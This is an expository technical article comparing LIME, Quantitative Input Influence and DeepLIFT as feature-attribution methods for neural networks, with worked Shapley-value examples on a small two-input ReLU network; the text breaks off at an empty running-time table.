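# Quantitative Input Influence and DeepLIFT as Alternatives to LIME for Explaining Neural-Network Outputs

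## What it means to attribute an output to inputs

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called its attribution, that measures the feature's share in the output. A feature can be a column in a table, a word in a text, a pixel or patch in an image, or a letter in a DNA sequence. An applicant whom a bank's model turned down might want to know how much her income counted against her, and a doctor might want to know which region of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

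LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), attributes an output to inputs by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs around one input. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) instead replaces inputs with random values and measures the change in the output. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) compares the input with a chosen reference input and passes the differences backwards through a neural network. The three methods can disagree about the same network and input, often because they measure different things.

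### What a network computes, and what an explainer can see

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has set the weights, the network is a function f that turns a list of features x into one or more output scores. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution method as one that finds the contribution of every input feature to a chosen output unit. A positive contribution raises the output and a negative one lowers it.

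A forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer. A backward pass goes from the output back to the input, usually to compute the gradient, which is the list of the output's partial derivatives, one for each feature. A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. By the chain rule, it is a sum over all paths from the feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every feature, however many there are.

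Running a backward pass requires access to a network's internals, which not everyone has. Datta, Sen and Zick introduced QII in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), and they assume only black-box access, meaning the complete control over inputs and full view of outputs that a software tester usually has. White-box access also includes the network's weights and its activations, which are the values its internal units take. LIME and QII work with black-box access, while DeepLIFT needs white-box access. Access also affects running time, because a black-box method needs a new forward pass for every change to the input. Ancona and colleagues mention one such method that can take hours for a single image.

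### Removing a feature means replacing it

The natural way to find out whether an input mattered is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. This comparison is difficult for a neural network because its inputs can't simply be removed. A network that takes ten numbers cannot run on nine, and if someone blacks out part of a photograph, the network processes the black pixels like any others.

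To remove a feature from the input of an already trained network, a method has to put something in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists how 26 explanation methods handle removal. Some insert zeros, and LIME inserts a default such as grey when it works on images. Others draw replacements at random and average the results. QII draws each removed feature from its own distribution in the data, regardless of the other features, while other methods draw only values that fit with the features still in place. A few methods avoid replacement by training a separate model for every subset of features, but then the predictions for the smaller subsets come from models other than the one being explained.

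No replacement is neutral in every setting. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the main paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use an all-zero image for handwritten digits because zero is the background. For DNA, they use the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The single comparison input that answers this question is called the reference, or a baseline in many papers.

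Random replacement can create implausible inputs. If a table holds age and years of employment, and a method redraws one without regard to the other, some of the resulting rows will pair an age of eight with a long employment history. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package of that name, warns that a model's output on such combinations has little practical meaning because its training never covered them. Using a single reference can cause the same problem, since a mixture of the real input and the reference can be just as implausible.

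### Sensitivity and contribution

How much a feature matters can mean two things. It can mean how the output would change if the feature changed slightly, which the gradient measures. It can also mean how much the feature contributed to the actual output, relative to some alternative.

Ancona and colleagues use a linear model of savings to distinguish an input's derivative from its contribution to the output. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow over ten years into a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the capital if it goes into the second investment. Suppose a saver puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second (the paper prints $1,000 for the last figure, evidently a slip). The first investment therefore contributes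 more, even though the second has the larger derivative. Both rankings are correct. A saver would use the derivatives to decide where to put new money and the contributions to see where the existing money came from. The contributions have to be measured against a baseline, which here is implicitly having invested nothing.

Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution. The terms can be confusing because most of the literature, including Covert and colleagues, uses "local" for explaining one prediction and "global" for explaining a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. LIME, QII and DeepLIFT can all explain one prediction.

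An input's contribution can be measured against a single reference input or against a population. DeepLIFT uses a single reference, so the amount to explain is f(x) minus f at the reference. QII uses a population, with random replacements representing the people or objects the model usually processes. When the comparison is with a population, the baseline is typically an average. For example, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes attributions as shares of the difference between one prediction and the global average prediction. A rejected applicant may well get different explanations depending on whether the comparison is with an empty application form or with the other applicants.

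### A network with two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the trouble with both derivatives and removal on a network small enough to check by hand:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = 1 − h. When the inputs are 0 or 1, it computes a logical "or". For example, a lender might approve anyone with a steady salary (x₁ = 1) or a guarantor (x₂ = 1) and turn away applicants who have neither.

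| x₁ | x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For the applicant with both, at (1,1), the chain rule gives the derivative of y with respect to x₁ as the product of three slopes: −1 from x₁ to the sum inside the ReLU, the slope of the ReLU, and −1 from h to y. The sum is −1, where the ReLU has slope 0, so the derivative is 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 for the same reason. At (0,0), the ReLU has slope 1 and both derivatives equal 1.

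Removing inputs one at a time works no better. Setting only x₁ or only x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Either input alone is enough to raise the output to its maximum, which Shrikumar and colleagues call saturation.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input version of this network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Replacing x = 2 with 0 reveals the effect that the gradient misses. In the two-input network, replacing one input at a time misses the effect too, because the other input alone keeps the output unchanged.

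The hidden unit is inactive at (1,1), with a value of 0, but its value at (0,0) is 1, and the output rises entirely because the unit falls from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) make the more general point in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first paper on DeepLIFT, that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information.

No single pair of attributions can describe every effect of removing inputs here. To match the effect of removing each input alone, a₁ and a₂ must both be 0, but to match the effect of removing both, their sum must be 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more broadly that the methods they compare match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only where the model behaves linearly. An attribution for a nonlinear network therefore leaves out some of these effects, and which ones it leaves out depends on the method.

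### The Shapley value

One widely used choice comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff or cost among the players who produced it. The Shapley value adds the players one at a time, records how much each arrival changes the total, and averages each player's changes over all possible orders of arrival. For attribution, the features are the players. Write N for the set of all n features, S for a subset of them, and v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is then

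φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The formula leaves v open, and this is where the replacement enters. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the name Baseline Shapley to the version in which an absent feature takes its value from the reference. For the small network at (1,1) with reference (0,0), the table supplies all four values: v is 0 with no feature present and 1 in the other three cases. With two features, both weights equal 1/2, so

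φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½,

and by symmetry φ₂ = ½. In words, x₁ earns the full 1 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second. The two halves add up to 1, the output at (1,1) minus the output at (0,0). Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, and other authors call it completeness or efficiency.

The attributions change if the reference is drawn at random from a population in which the four corners of the table are equally common. The average output is then ¾, so only ¼ remains to be explained, and each input gets ⅛. Three of the four possible references already have an output of 1, so for them there is no difference to divide between the inputs.

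Much of the Shapley value's appeal rests on a theorem that it is the only rule that divides up the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the result, and produces shares that add up correctly when two games are combined. Sundararajan and Najmi object that these guarantees apply to v and not to the model. They take a model that computes y² and ignores its other input x, and data in which x and y are almost always small but, very rarely, both equal 5. At the point (5,5) the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. If v is the average output over the data points that agree with the features in S, then knowing that x is 5 is enough to infer that y is 5 too. The rule therefore splits the difference evenly, giving 11.25 to y and 11.25 to x, even though the model ignores x. They found the same effect in a linear model that was trained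 on records of 442 diabetes patients and used only three of its ten features. This version of the Shapley value gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

*InstaSHAP* (2025), however, argues that fixed references and independent random draws put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data, and *shapr* warns about implausible inputs. Which objection matters more depends on the purpose of the explanation. Crediting an input the network doesn't use is an error if the goal is to learn what the network does with its inputs, but it can be correct if the goal is to learn what a feature's value reveals about the likely output. QII and DeepLIFT both serve the first goal.

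The other drawback is the amount of computation, since the exact formula needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so even one randomly sampled order takes 10,000 calls to the network. Practical methods approximate the value, for example by sampling orders.

Researchers used Shapley values to explain predictions before LIME, QII and DeepLIFT appeared. *shapr* credits the idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010, and Covert and colleagues list a 2009 version that trained a separate model for each subset of inputs. LIME followed in February 2016. Datta and colleagues presented QII at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016, the same month the first DeepLIFT preprint came out. The revised DeepLIFT paper of April 2017 added a separate treatment of positive and negative contributions.

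## How LIME fits a local linear model

LIME runs the model on a random sample of feature subsets, whereas computing the exact Shapley value requires every subset. It then fits a linear formula to the results. This formula is a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near one input, and its coefficients are the attributions.

### The steps

Ribeiro and colleagues first choose units that a person can understand, which may differ from the units the model uses. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, but LIME describes a text by which words it contains. For an image, the units are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME represents an input with d units by a mask, which is a list of d ones and zeros. The original input's mask is all ones, and changing a 1 to a 0 switches that unit off.

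LIME then draws random masks. In the paper's version, it first picks how many units to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. To turn each mask z′ into an input z that the model can process, LIME deletes the words or greys out the patches that were not kept. "The movie was bad" might become "movie bad". The model computes f(z) for each altered input. For a classifier, f is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. When Google's Inception network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", Ribeiro and colleagues obtained three explanations with different patches. The guitar was acoustic, and the patches for "electric guitar" suggested that its fretboard had caused the mistake.

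Some masks leave the input almost whole and others remove most of it. LIME therefore gives each sample the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the original input x and the altered one, and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at the original, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at twice that distance. The paper suggests cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images.

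In the last step, LIME fits the linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features, ten in the guitar example, to keep the explanation short. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so they select them with Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A strong penalty keeps every coefficient at zero, and as it weakens, more features get nonzero coefficients. LIME stops at K features and computes their final coefficients by weighted least squares, without the penalty.

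A coefficient is the change in the surrogate's output when a unit goes from off to on. It therefore estimates the unit's contribution relative to whatever replaces the unit when it is off, and generally differs from a derivative.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

G is the family of surrogates under consideration. The paper uses linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, though decision trees or lists of rules would fit the same scheme. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model around x:

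L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

The sum runs over the samples. The model f takes the altered input z, while the surrogate g takes only the mask z′. A large error on a distant sample adds little to the sum because the sample's weight is small.

Ω(g) measures the surrogate's complexity. For a linear model, it is zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so K is a strict limit. Raising K can lower the error, but it lengthens the list a person has to read. The Lasso step finds an approximate solution to this problem.

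### The two-input network

The network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) has only four masks at the input (1,1), so its LIME fit can be worked out by hand. Switching an input off sets it to 0. The full input has weight 1, each mask with one feature has weight a, and the empty mask has weight b. Each mask appears once, and the surrogate is g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₀ is the intercept.

The two inputs play the same role, so w₁ = w₂ = w. The fit minimises

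(1 − w₀ − 2w)² + 2a(1 − w₀ − w)² + b·w₀².

Setting the derivatives with respect to w₀ and w to zero gives two linear equations, whose solution is

w = (a + 1)b / (ab + 2b + a).

| Mask | Network's output | Weight | Surrogate, a = b = 1 | Surrogate, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 1 | a | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| (0,0) | 0 | b | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Coefficient w | | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

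With equal weights, each input gets 1/2, which here equals its Shapley value. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, each gets 1/3, so the two attributions add up to only 2/3 of the output's rise from 0 to 1. Kernel SHAP, a later method, uses weights that make the coefficients approach Shapley values in general.

If D is the Euclidean distance between masks, D² is 1 when one feature is missing and 2 when both are, so b = a² and the formula simplifies to w = a/(1 + a). As the kernel narrows, both a and the coefficient approach 0. A very narrow kernel gives the same answer as removing one input at a time, and a very wide one gives the Shapley value. For an applicant with a salary and a guarantor, LIME could attribute half of her approval to the salary, a third of it or almost none, depending on the kernel width, even with the same network, input and replacement.

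### How the software differs from the paper

The LIME paper deals with text and images. The accompanying software also handles tables, with a procedure different enough to change what "local" means. According to the LIME documentation, the tabular version needs training data, or summary statistics from it, as well as black-box access to the model. It uses the data to divide each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles.

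According to Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the software then picks one of the four bins at random for each column and draws a value from inside it. The mask has a 1 where the sample falls in the same bin as the row being explained and a 0 elsewhere. An explanation then concerns a range, such as "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8". Two applicants who fall in the same bins on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning also removes the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the model's gradient.

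These samples cover the whole range of the data. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes them as closer to a global than a local neighbourhood and says that the weighting counterbalances this. At the default settings, however, the weighting is weak. The software computes exp(−D²/2ν²), where D² is the number of columns whose bin differs and the width ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A row that shares no bin with the applicant's therefore has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, however many columns there are, compared with 1 for her own. In the two-input example, this default width would make each coefficient about 0.39.

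The image version also samples far from the original. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that LIME switches off each patch with probability 1/2, replacing it with its mean colour. With 100 patches, nearly all samples lose between 35 and 65 of them, so the surrogate learns mostly from pictures missing about half their content. At the default width of 0.25, a picture missing exactly half its patches has a weight of about 0.5.

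The software also fits the model differently. By default, it selects features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. The user can choose lasso instead. The software then fits the final model by ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficients and so pulls them slightly towards zero.

The kernel width and number of samples vary between users and libraries. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and 200 samples, while DEEL-AI's Xplique library defaults to a width of 45 and 150 samples. A width is hard to interpret without knowing the distance it applies to, because the same number can be narrow on one scale and wide on another. Garreau and von Luxburg found that a coefficient can become zero at certain widths.

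No single width suits every input either. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) explain a fifth-degree polynomial with a single feature, so a plot can show what a good local line would look like. At one of the points they examine, the default width and a width of 1/2 are both too large, because the curve still bends inside the neighbourhood. A width near 1/4 looks reasonable. With many features there is no such plot, and the curvature in one region is a poor guide to the curvature in another.

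### Cost

LIME's running time depends mainly on the number of samples and the time the model takes to process each one, and hardly at all on the size of the training set. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from the Inception network took about 10 minutes.

Image explanations are now much faster. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, needed about 4.4 seconds per image for a later version of Inception on a modern graphics processor. LIME is still slower than methods that use a backward pass. On satellite and aerial images, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports 28.63 seconds for LIME and 0.26 for DeepLIFT, so LIME took about 110 times as long. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, took 2.04 seconds.

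LIME can also be slow on tabular models. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), it took 14.6 seconds per prediction with 500 samples. It used a tenth as many samples as for the 2016 forest but took about five times as long. Growth in model size can offset the gains from faster hardware.

### What LIME cannot express, and what it offers

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME from the start. They illustrated the first with a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of patches cannot express it, but LIME will still return a list of patches. Different units could solve this, but the user would first have to suspect that the tint matters.

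They also accept that a model may curve so strongly, even close to the input, that no linear surrogate is faithful to it. The two-input network is a small example of this. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-based one that can follow a bent boundary, but the user no longer gets a single number per feature.

LIME explains a prediction in units its reader understands, such as words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post listed words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader can see from such a list that something is wrong without knowing how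 the classifier works.

The units can also be larger than words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to language models with each sentence of the prompt as a feature. This leaves about 15 to 24 features instead of a long sequence of word fragments. To give an overview of a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues add SP-LIME, which picks a few inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features without repeating one another.

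LIME also measures how closely the surrogate follows the model on the samples used to fit it. The software returns this as R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the two-input example, R² is 2/3 with equal weights and 1/2 with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. It goes to 0 as the kernel narrows, even though the weighted squared error also goes to 0, because the outputs close to (1,1) hardly vary. A low R² can therefore mean that the model is curved or that it is nearly flat. A high R² means only that the surrogate fits the sampled inputs, which may be unlike any the model receives in use.

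### Newer ways to sample and weight

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME and groups the problems they address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability (random sampling makes repeated runs differ) and efficiency. Several recent variants change the samples because masked inputs are often off-distribution (unlike anything in the training data).

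For images, Lindl and colleagues fill the missing patches with LaMa, a neural network that paints plausible content into gaps. They motivate this with a photograph of a sticking plaster, in which the plaster should be the most important patch. It ranked first with LaMa's fill, but not with any of eight simple fills, including black and various average colours. In a picture of three rose hips, however, slivers left at the edges of the mask were enough for LaMa to paint the hips back in. They fixed this by widening each mask by a few pixels.

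They then compared perturbed images with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the distance between two sets of images in a network's internal features. Lower scores mean the sets are closer. Their method scored 6.7 and standard LIME scored 30.5. An earlier variant, which used an older network to paint in the gaps, scored 56.5. This was worse than using plain average colours, so painting in the gaps does not by itself make the samples realistic. Their method took about 9 seconds to explain each image, roughly twice as long as LIME.

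Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, do the same for text with a language model. The model fills in the masked words so that each sample reads as a fluent sentence, and leaves the unmasked words unchanged. Half of the 20 samples per text are meant to keep the classifier's label and half to reverse it. The weighting now averages word overlap and similarity in meaning. On 150 texts, they compared the resulting word rankings with the words that human annotators had marked as decisive, using the area under the ROC curve, where a random ranking scores 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, 34% and 135% above standard LIME.

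These gains are hard to interpret. The 135% gain implies that standard LIME scored about 0.25, far below chance, which suggests a problem with the comparison. Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with a kernel width of 0.75 and call this the default, but the LIME documentation gives 25 for text. Agreement with annotators also differs from faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. And because the language model is instructed to reverse the label, how it weights words can affect the explanation.

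Stadler and colleagues change the sampling to save computation. With a narrow kernel, many random samples have weights barely above zero, so running the model on them adds little to the fit. They use the statistical theory of experimental design to find the most informative positions, which for one feature are two points on either side of the input, and scatter the samples closely around them. On the polynomial, with only ten samples per explanation, their surrogate followed the curve better than LIME's at almost all of the 11 points they tested. However, they set the kernel width with a procedure that runs LIME many times, which they acknowledge would be impractical for a model that needs a lot of computation.

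*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes SMILE, which computes the sample weights from the Wasserstein distance instead of the cosine distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how much one distribution of values must shift to match another. Two samples with the same number of missing units can therefore receive different weights, whereas in Garreau and Mardaoui's account of LIME's image software, the weight depends only on how many patches are missing.

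## How QII measures influence by randomised intervention

Like LIME, QII runs the model on altered inputs, but it doesn't fit a surrogate to the results and has no kernel width to set. The user instead chooses which property of the outputs to measure and where the random replacement values come from. A feature's influence depends on both choices.

### Redrawing one feature

Datta and colleagues explain the idea with a moving company that uses a classifier to decide whom to hire based on age, gender, lifting ability, marital status and education. In this example, men can lift more than women on average, so gender and lifting ability are correlated with each other and with being hired. An analyst sees that the classifier approves 20% of the women and wants to know whether gender is the reason. She replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value and runs the classifier again, and the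 number of women it approves stays the same. When she randomises lifting ability instead, the hiring of women rises by 20%.

She concludes that lifting ability influences the decisions about women more than gender does. She could not have separated the effects of the two features using correlations alone. The distinction can matter in US discrimination law, where an employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

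To state this formally, let X be an input from the data and U a second input drawn independently from the same data. X₋ᵢUᵢ is the input that takes feature i from U and all other features from X. A quantity of interest, Q, is a number that summarises the model's outputs, such as the share of women it approves. The influence of feature i on Q is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

Replacing Xᵢ with Uᵢ is a randomised intervention. In the hiring example, gender has an influence of 0. Lifting ability has a negative influence because the classifier approves fewer women when it uses their real lifting ability than when it uses a randomly assigned one.

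In practice, the random value comes from a randomly chosen record in the data, so common values turn up more often than rare ones. Choosing it without regard to the person's other features breaks the correlation between gender and lifting ability, though it can also create unrealistic combinations of features. A feature that the model doesn't use always has an influence of 0. When Datta and colleagues trained classifiers without gender as an input, gender had no influence even though the decisions still correlated with it.

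### Quantities of interest

For one person x, the quantity of interest is the probability that the classifier gives x a positive outcome. The same definition works for models with numerical outputs, such as a network's score. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) applies it to predicted film ratings, where the influence of feature i is

ι(i) = f(x) − E[ f(x₋ᵢuᵢ) ],

the actual prediction minus the average prediction after redrawing feature i.

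If the classifier outputs only a label, QII can instead measure the probability that redrawing the feature changes x's label. Averaging this probability over everyone in the data measures how much the feature affects the classifier's decisions overall. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) relates this average to permutation importance, an older technique that shuffles one column of the data and measures the loss of accuracy. Unlike permutation importance, average QII does not require the correct labels, because it only compares the model's outputs with one another.

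For a group, the quantity of interest is the share of its members who get a positive outcome. An analyst may also want to explain the gap in this share between two groups. Under the US "80% rule" for employers, the selection rate in a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate outside it. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the rates instead of their ratio, because the ratio is unstable when few people are selected.

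They measured influence on such gaps in two hypothetical applications. One was an income classifier trained on the Adult dataset, which consists of US census records with a label for whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. Redrawing marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes by 0.09, while redrawing sex narrowed it by 0.07. The other classifier predicted whether young Americans had a history of arrests. Redrawing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the classifier's use of drug history made its decisions more even. (Datta and colleagues print these influences with the opposite sign to their definition, as the change that the intervention causes.)

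### From single features to sets

Redrawing one feature at a time often has no effect on the output. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 only for people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, redrawing age or income alone can't change the outcome, but redrawing both can. In the real-world Adult data, more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated had no feature with any influence on its own.

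This is partly because a label changes only when the model's score crosses a threshold. A network's probability score can reflect smaller changes, but saturation can still hide the effect of a single input.

An earlier measure, from Datta, Datta and colleagues' *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), had the same limitation. It counted how often changing one feature changes the label, using only the inputs already in a dataset. The basic version did not account for how common each input is or change several features together.

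QII extends the definition to a set of features S by redrawing all of them:

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ).

The marginal influence of feature i on top of S is the extra effect of redrawing i along with the features in S, or ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S). Because this influence can vary a lot with S, Datta and colleagues average it over all orders of randomising the features. Every order also occurs in reverse, so the result is the same as that of the Shapley formula from the introduction, which puts the real values in place one by one.

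The two-input network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) shows how the Shapley average captures influence that redrawing a single input misses. The input is (1,1), and in the data x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Redrawing x₁ alone leaves the output at 1 because x₂ is still 1, so the influence of x₁ is 0, and the same holds for x₂. Redrawing both gives (0,0) a quarter of the time, which lowers the average output to 3/4, so the pair has an influence of 1/4. Each input adds 0 if QII randomises it first and 1/4 if it randomises it second, so its Shapley average is 1/8.

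The Shapley averages for the label a person received add up to the probability that a randomly chosen person gets a different label, so the total is larger for rarer labels. If a lender approves 90% of applicants, the averages sum to 0.1 for an approved applicant and 0.9 for a rejected one.

Datta and colleagues used these averages to write "personalised transparency reports". One was for "Mr. X", a 23-year-old whom the income classifier labelled as low income even though he had capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. In his report, marital status, relationship status and education had the most influence on the result. Another report was for "Mr. Z", who had no history of drug use or smoking but received a positive prediction from the arrest classifier. His race, age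 and gender were the most influential features.

The Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power, is another possible average. It gives every set of the other features the same weight. With many features, most sets contain about half of them, so the effects of redrawing only a few or nearly all contribute little to the index. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight and, unlike the Banzhaf index, guarantees that the attributions add up to the total influence.

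### Choosing the intervention

Datta and colleagues generalise all of this into a transparency schema, in which the user makes four choices:

- the quantity of interest
- the intervention distribution, which supplies the replacement values
- the difference measure, which is subtraction for single numbers but could be a distance between two probability distributions
- the aggregation technique, such as the Shapley value

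*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits QII with separating the question about influence from the method of estimating it. An attribution has a definite meaning only once the user has specified the intervention.

The intervention can also be constant instead of random. A constant intervention takes all replacement values from one chosen input, which turns QII into a comparison with a reference. Datta and colleagues suggest it for questions such as which features explain why person A got a different result from person B, where B's features serve as the replacements.

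If the intervention in the two-input network always sets inputs to 0 instead of drawing them from fair coin flips, each input's attribution rises from 1/8 to 1/2, which is the Baseline Shapley attribution from the introduction.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that Shapley attributions with random replacements are the average of the attributions for each possible constant reference. In the network, the reference (0,0) gives each input an attribution of 1/2 and the other three corners give 0, so the average is 1/8. Averaging makes confidence intervals easy to calculate, but if the attributions vary widely between references, the average hides very different comparisons.

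Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, classify QII as drawing each replacement separately when it replaces several inputs at once. Merrick and Taly and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classify it the same way. Copying all the replacements from one record would instead preserve any correlation among them.

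The original definition, however, uses joint draws. Datta and colleagues state that they draw the features in S from their joint distribution, and their estimation formulas take all the replacement values from the same record. Their result about the sum of the attributions also depends on joint draws. Redrawing all the features jointly gives another real person from the data, whereas drawing them separately can mix values from several people. The paper's remark that interventions come "independently from the priors of the given input" may have caused the confusion, but it fits the formulas if it means that the draws are independent of the original person's values.

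Merrick and Taly's hiring example shows how the attributions can change depending on whether inputs are drawn separately or jointly. The model accepts only men who lift well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, separate draws attribute 0.075 to gender and 0.475 to lifting, the values that Merrick and Taly list for QII. Joint draws give 0.05 and 0.45, which they list for Kernel SHAP. Datta and colleagues define Shapley QII with joint draws, so for one person's prediction it has the same target as Kernel SHAP.

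Joint draws can matter more in the two-input network. Suppose that half the applicants have both a salary and a guarantor and half have neither:

| Replacement values | Average output, one input replaced | Average output, both replaced | Attribution to each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from one record | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Each from a separate record | 1 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Constant (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

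Drawing replacement values jointly keeps them consistent with one another, but not with the features left unchanged. For example, redrawing only the salary can produce an applicant with a guarantor and no salary, even though nobody in the data has that combination.

### Sampling and running time

QII estimates the data distribution from the dataset. Calculating the exact influence of one set of features on one person's result requires a model call for every record that could supply replacement values. Doing so for a whole population requires a call for every pair of records. The Adult dataset contains about 31,000 records, so the population calculation would take nearly a billion calls for each set of features.

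Datta and colleagues therefore use a random sample of the records. The Hoeffding bound, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, limits the error. To keep the error in an average of values between 0 and 1 below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it's enough to take

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. For an error below 0.01 with 95% probability, the formula gives about 18,400 samples. Datta and colleagues used 37,000, which they derived from a looser version of the bound without the factor of 2. Precision is expensive, because reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples.

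The bound covers the influence of one set. A Shapley report also has to average over many sets, and *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) lists the cost of these two layers of averaging as a major drawback of QII. Datta and colleagues measured the following times in seconds on the Adult data, with 37,000 samples per computation and an Intel i7 computer:

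| Computation | Logistic regression | Kernel SVM | Decision tree | Decision forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
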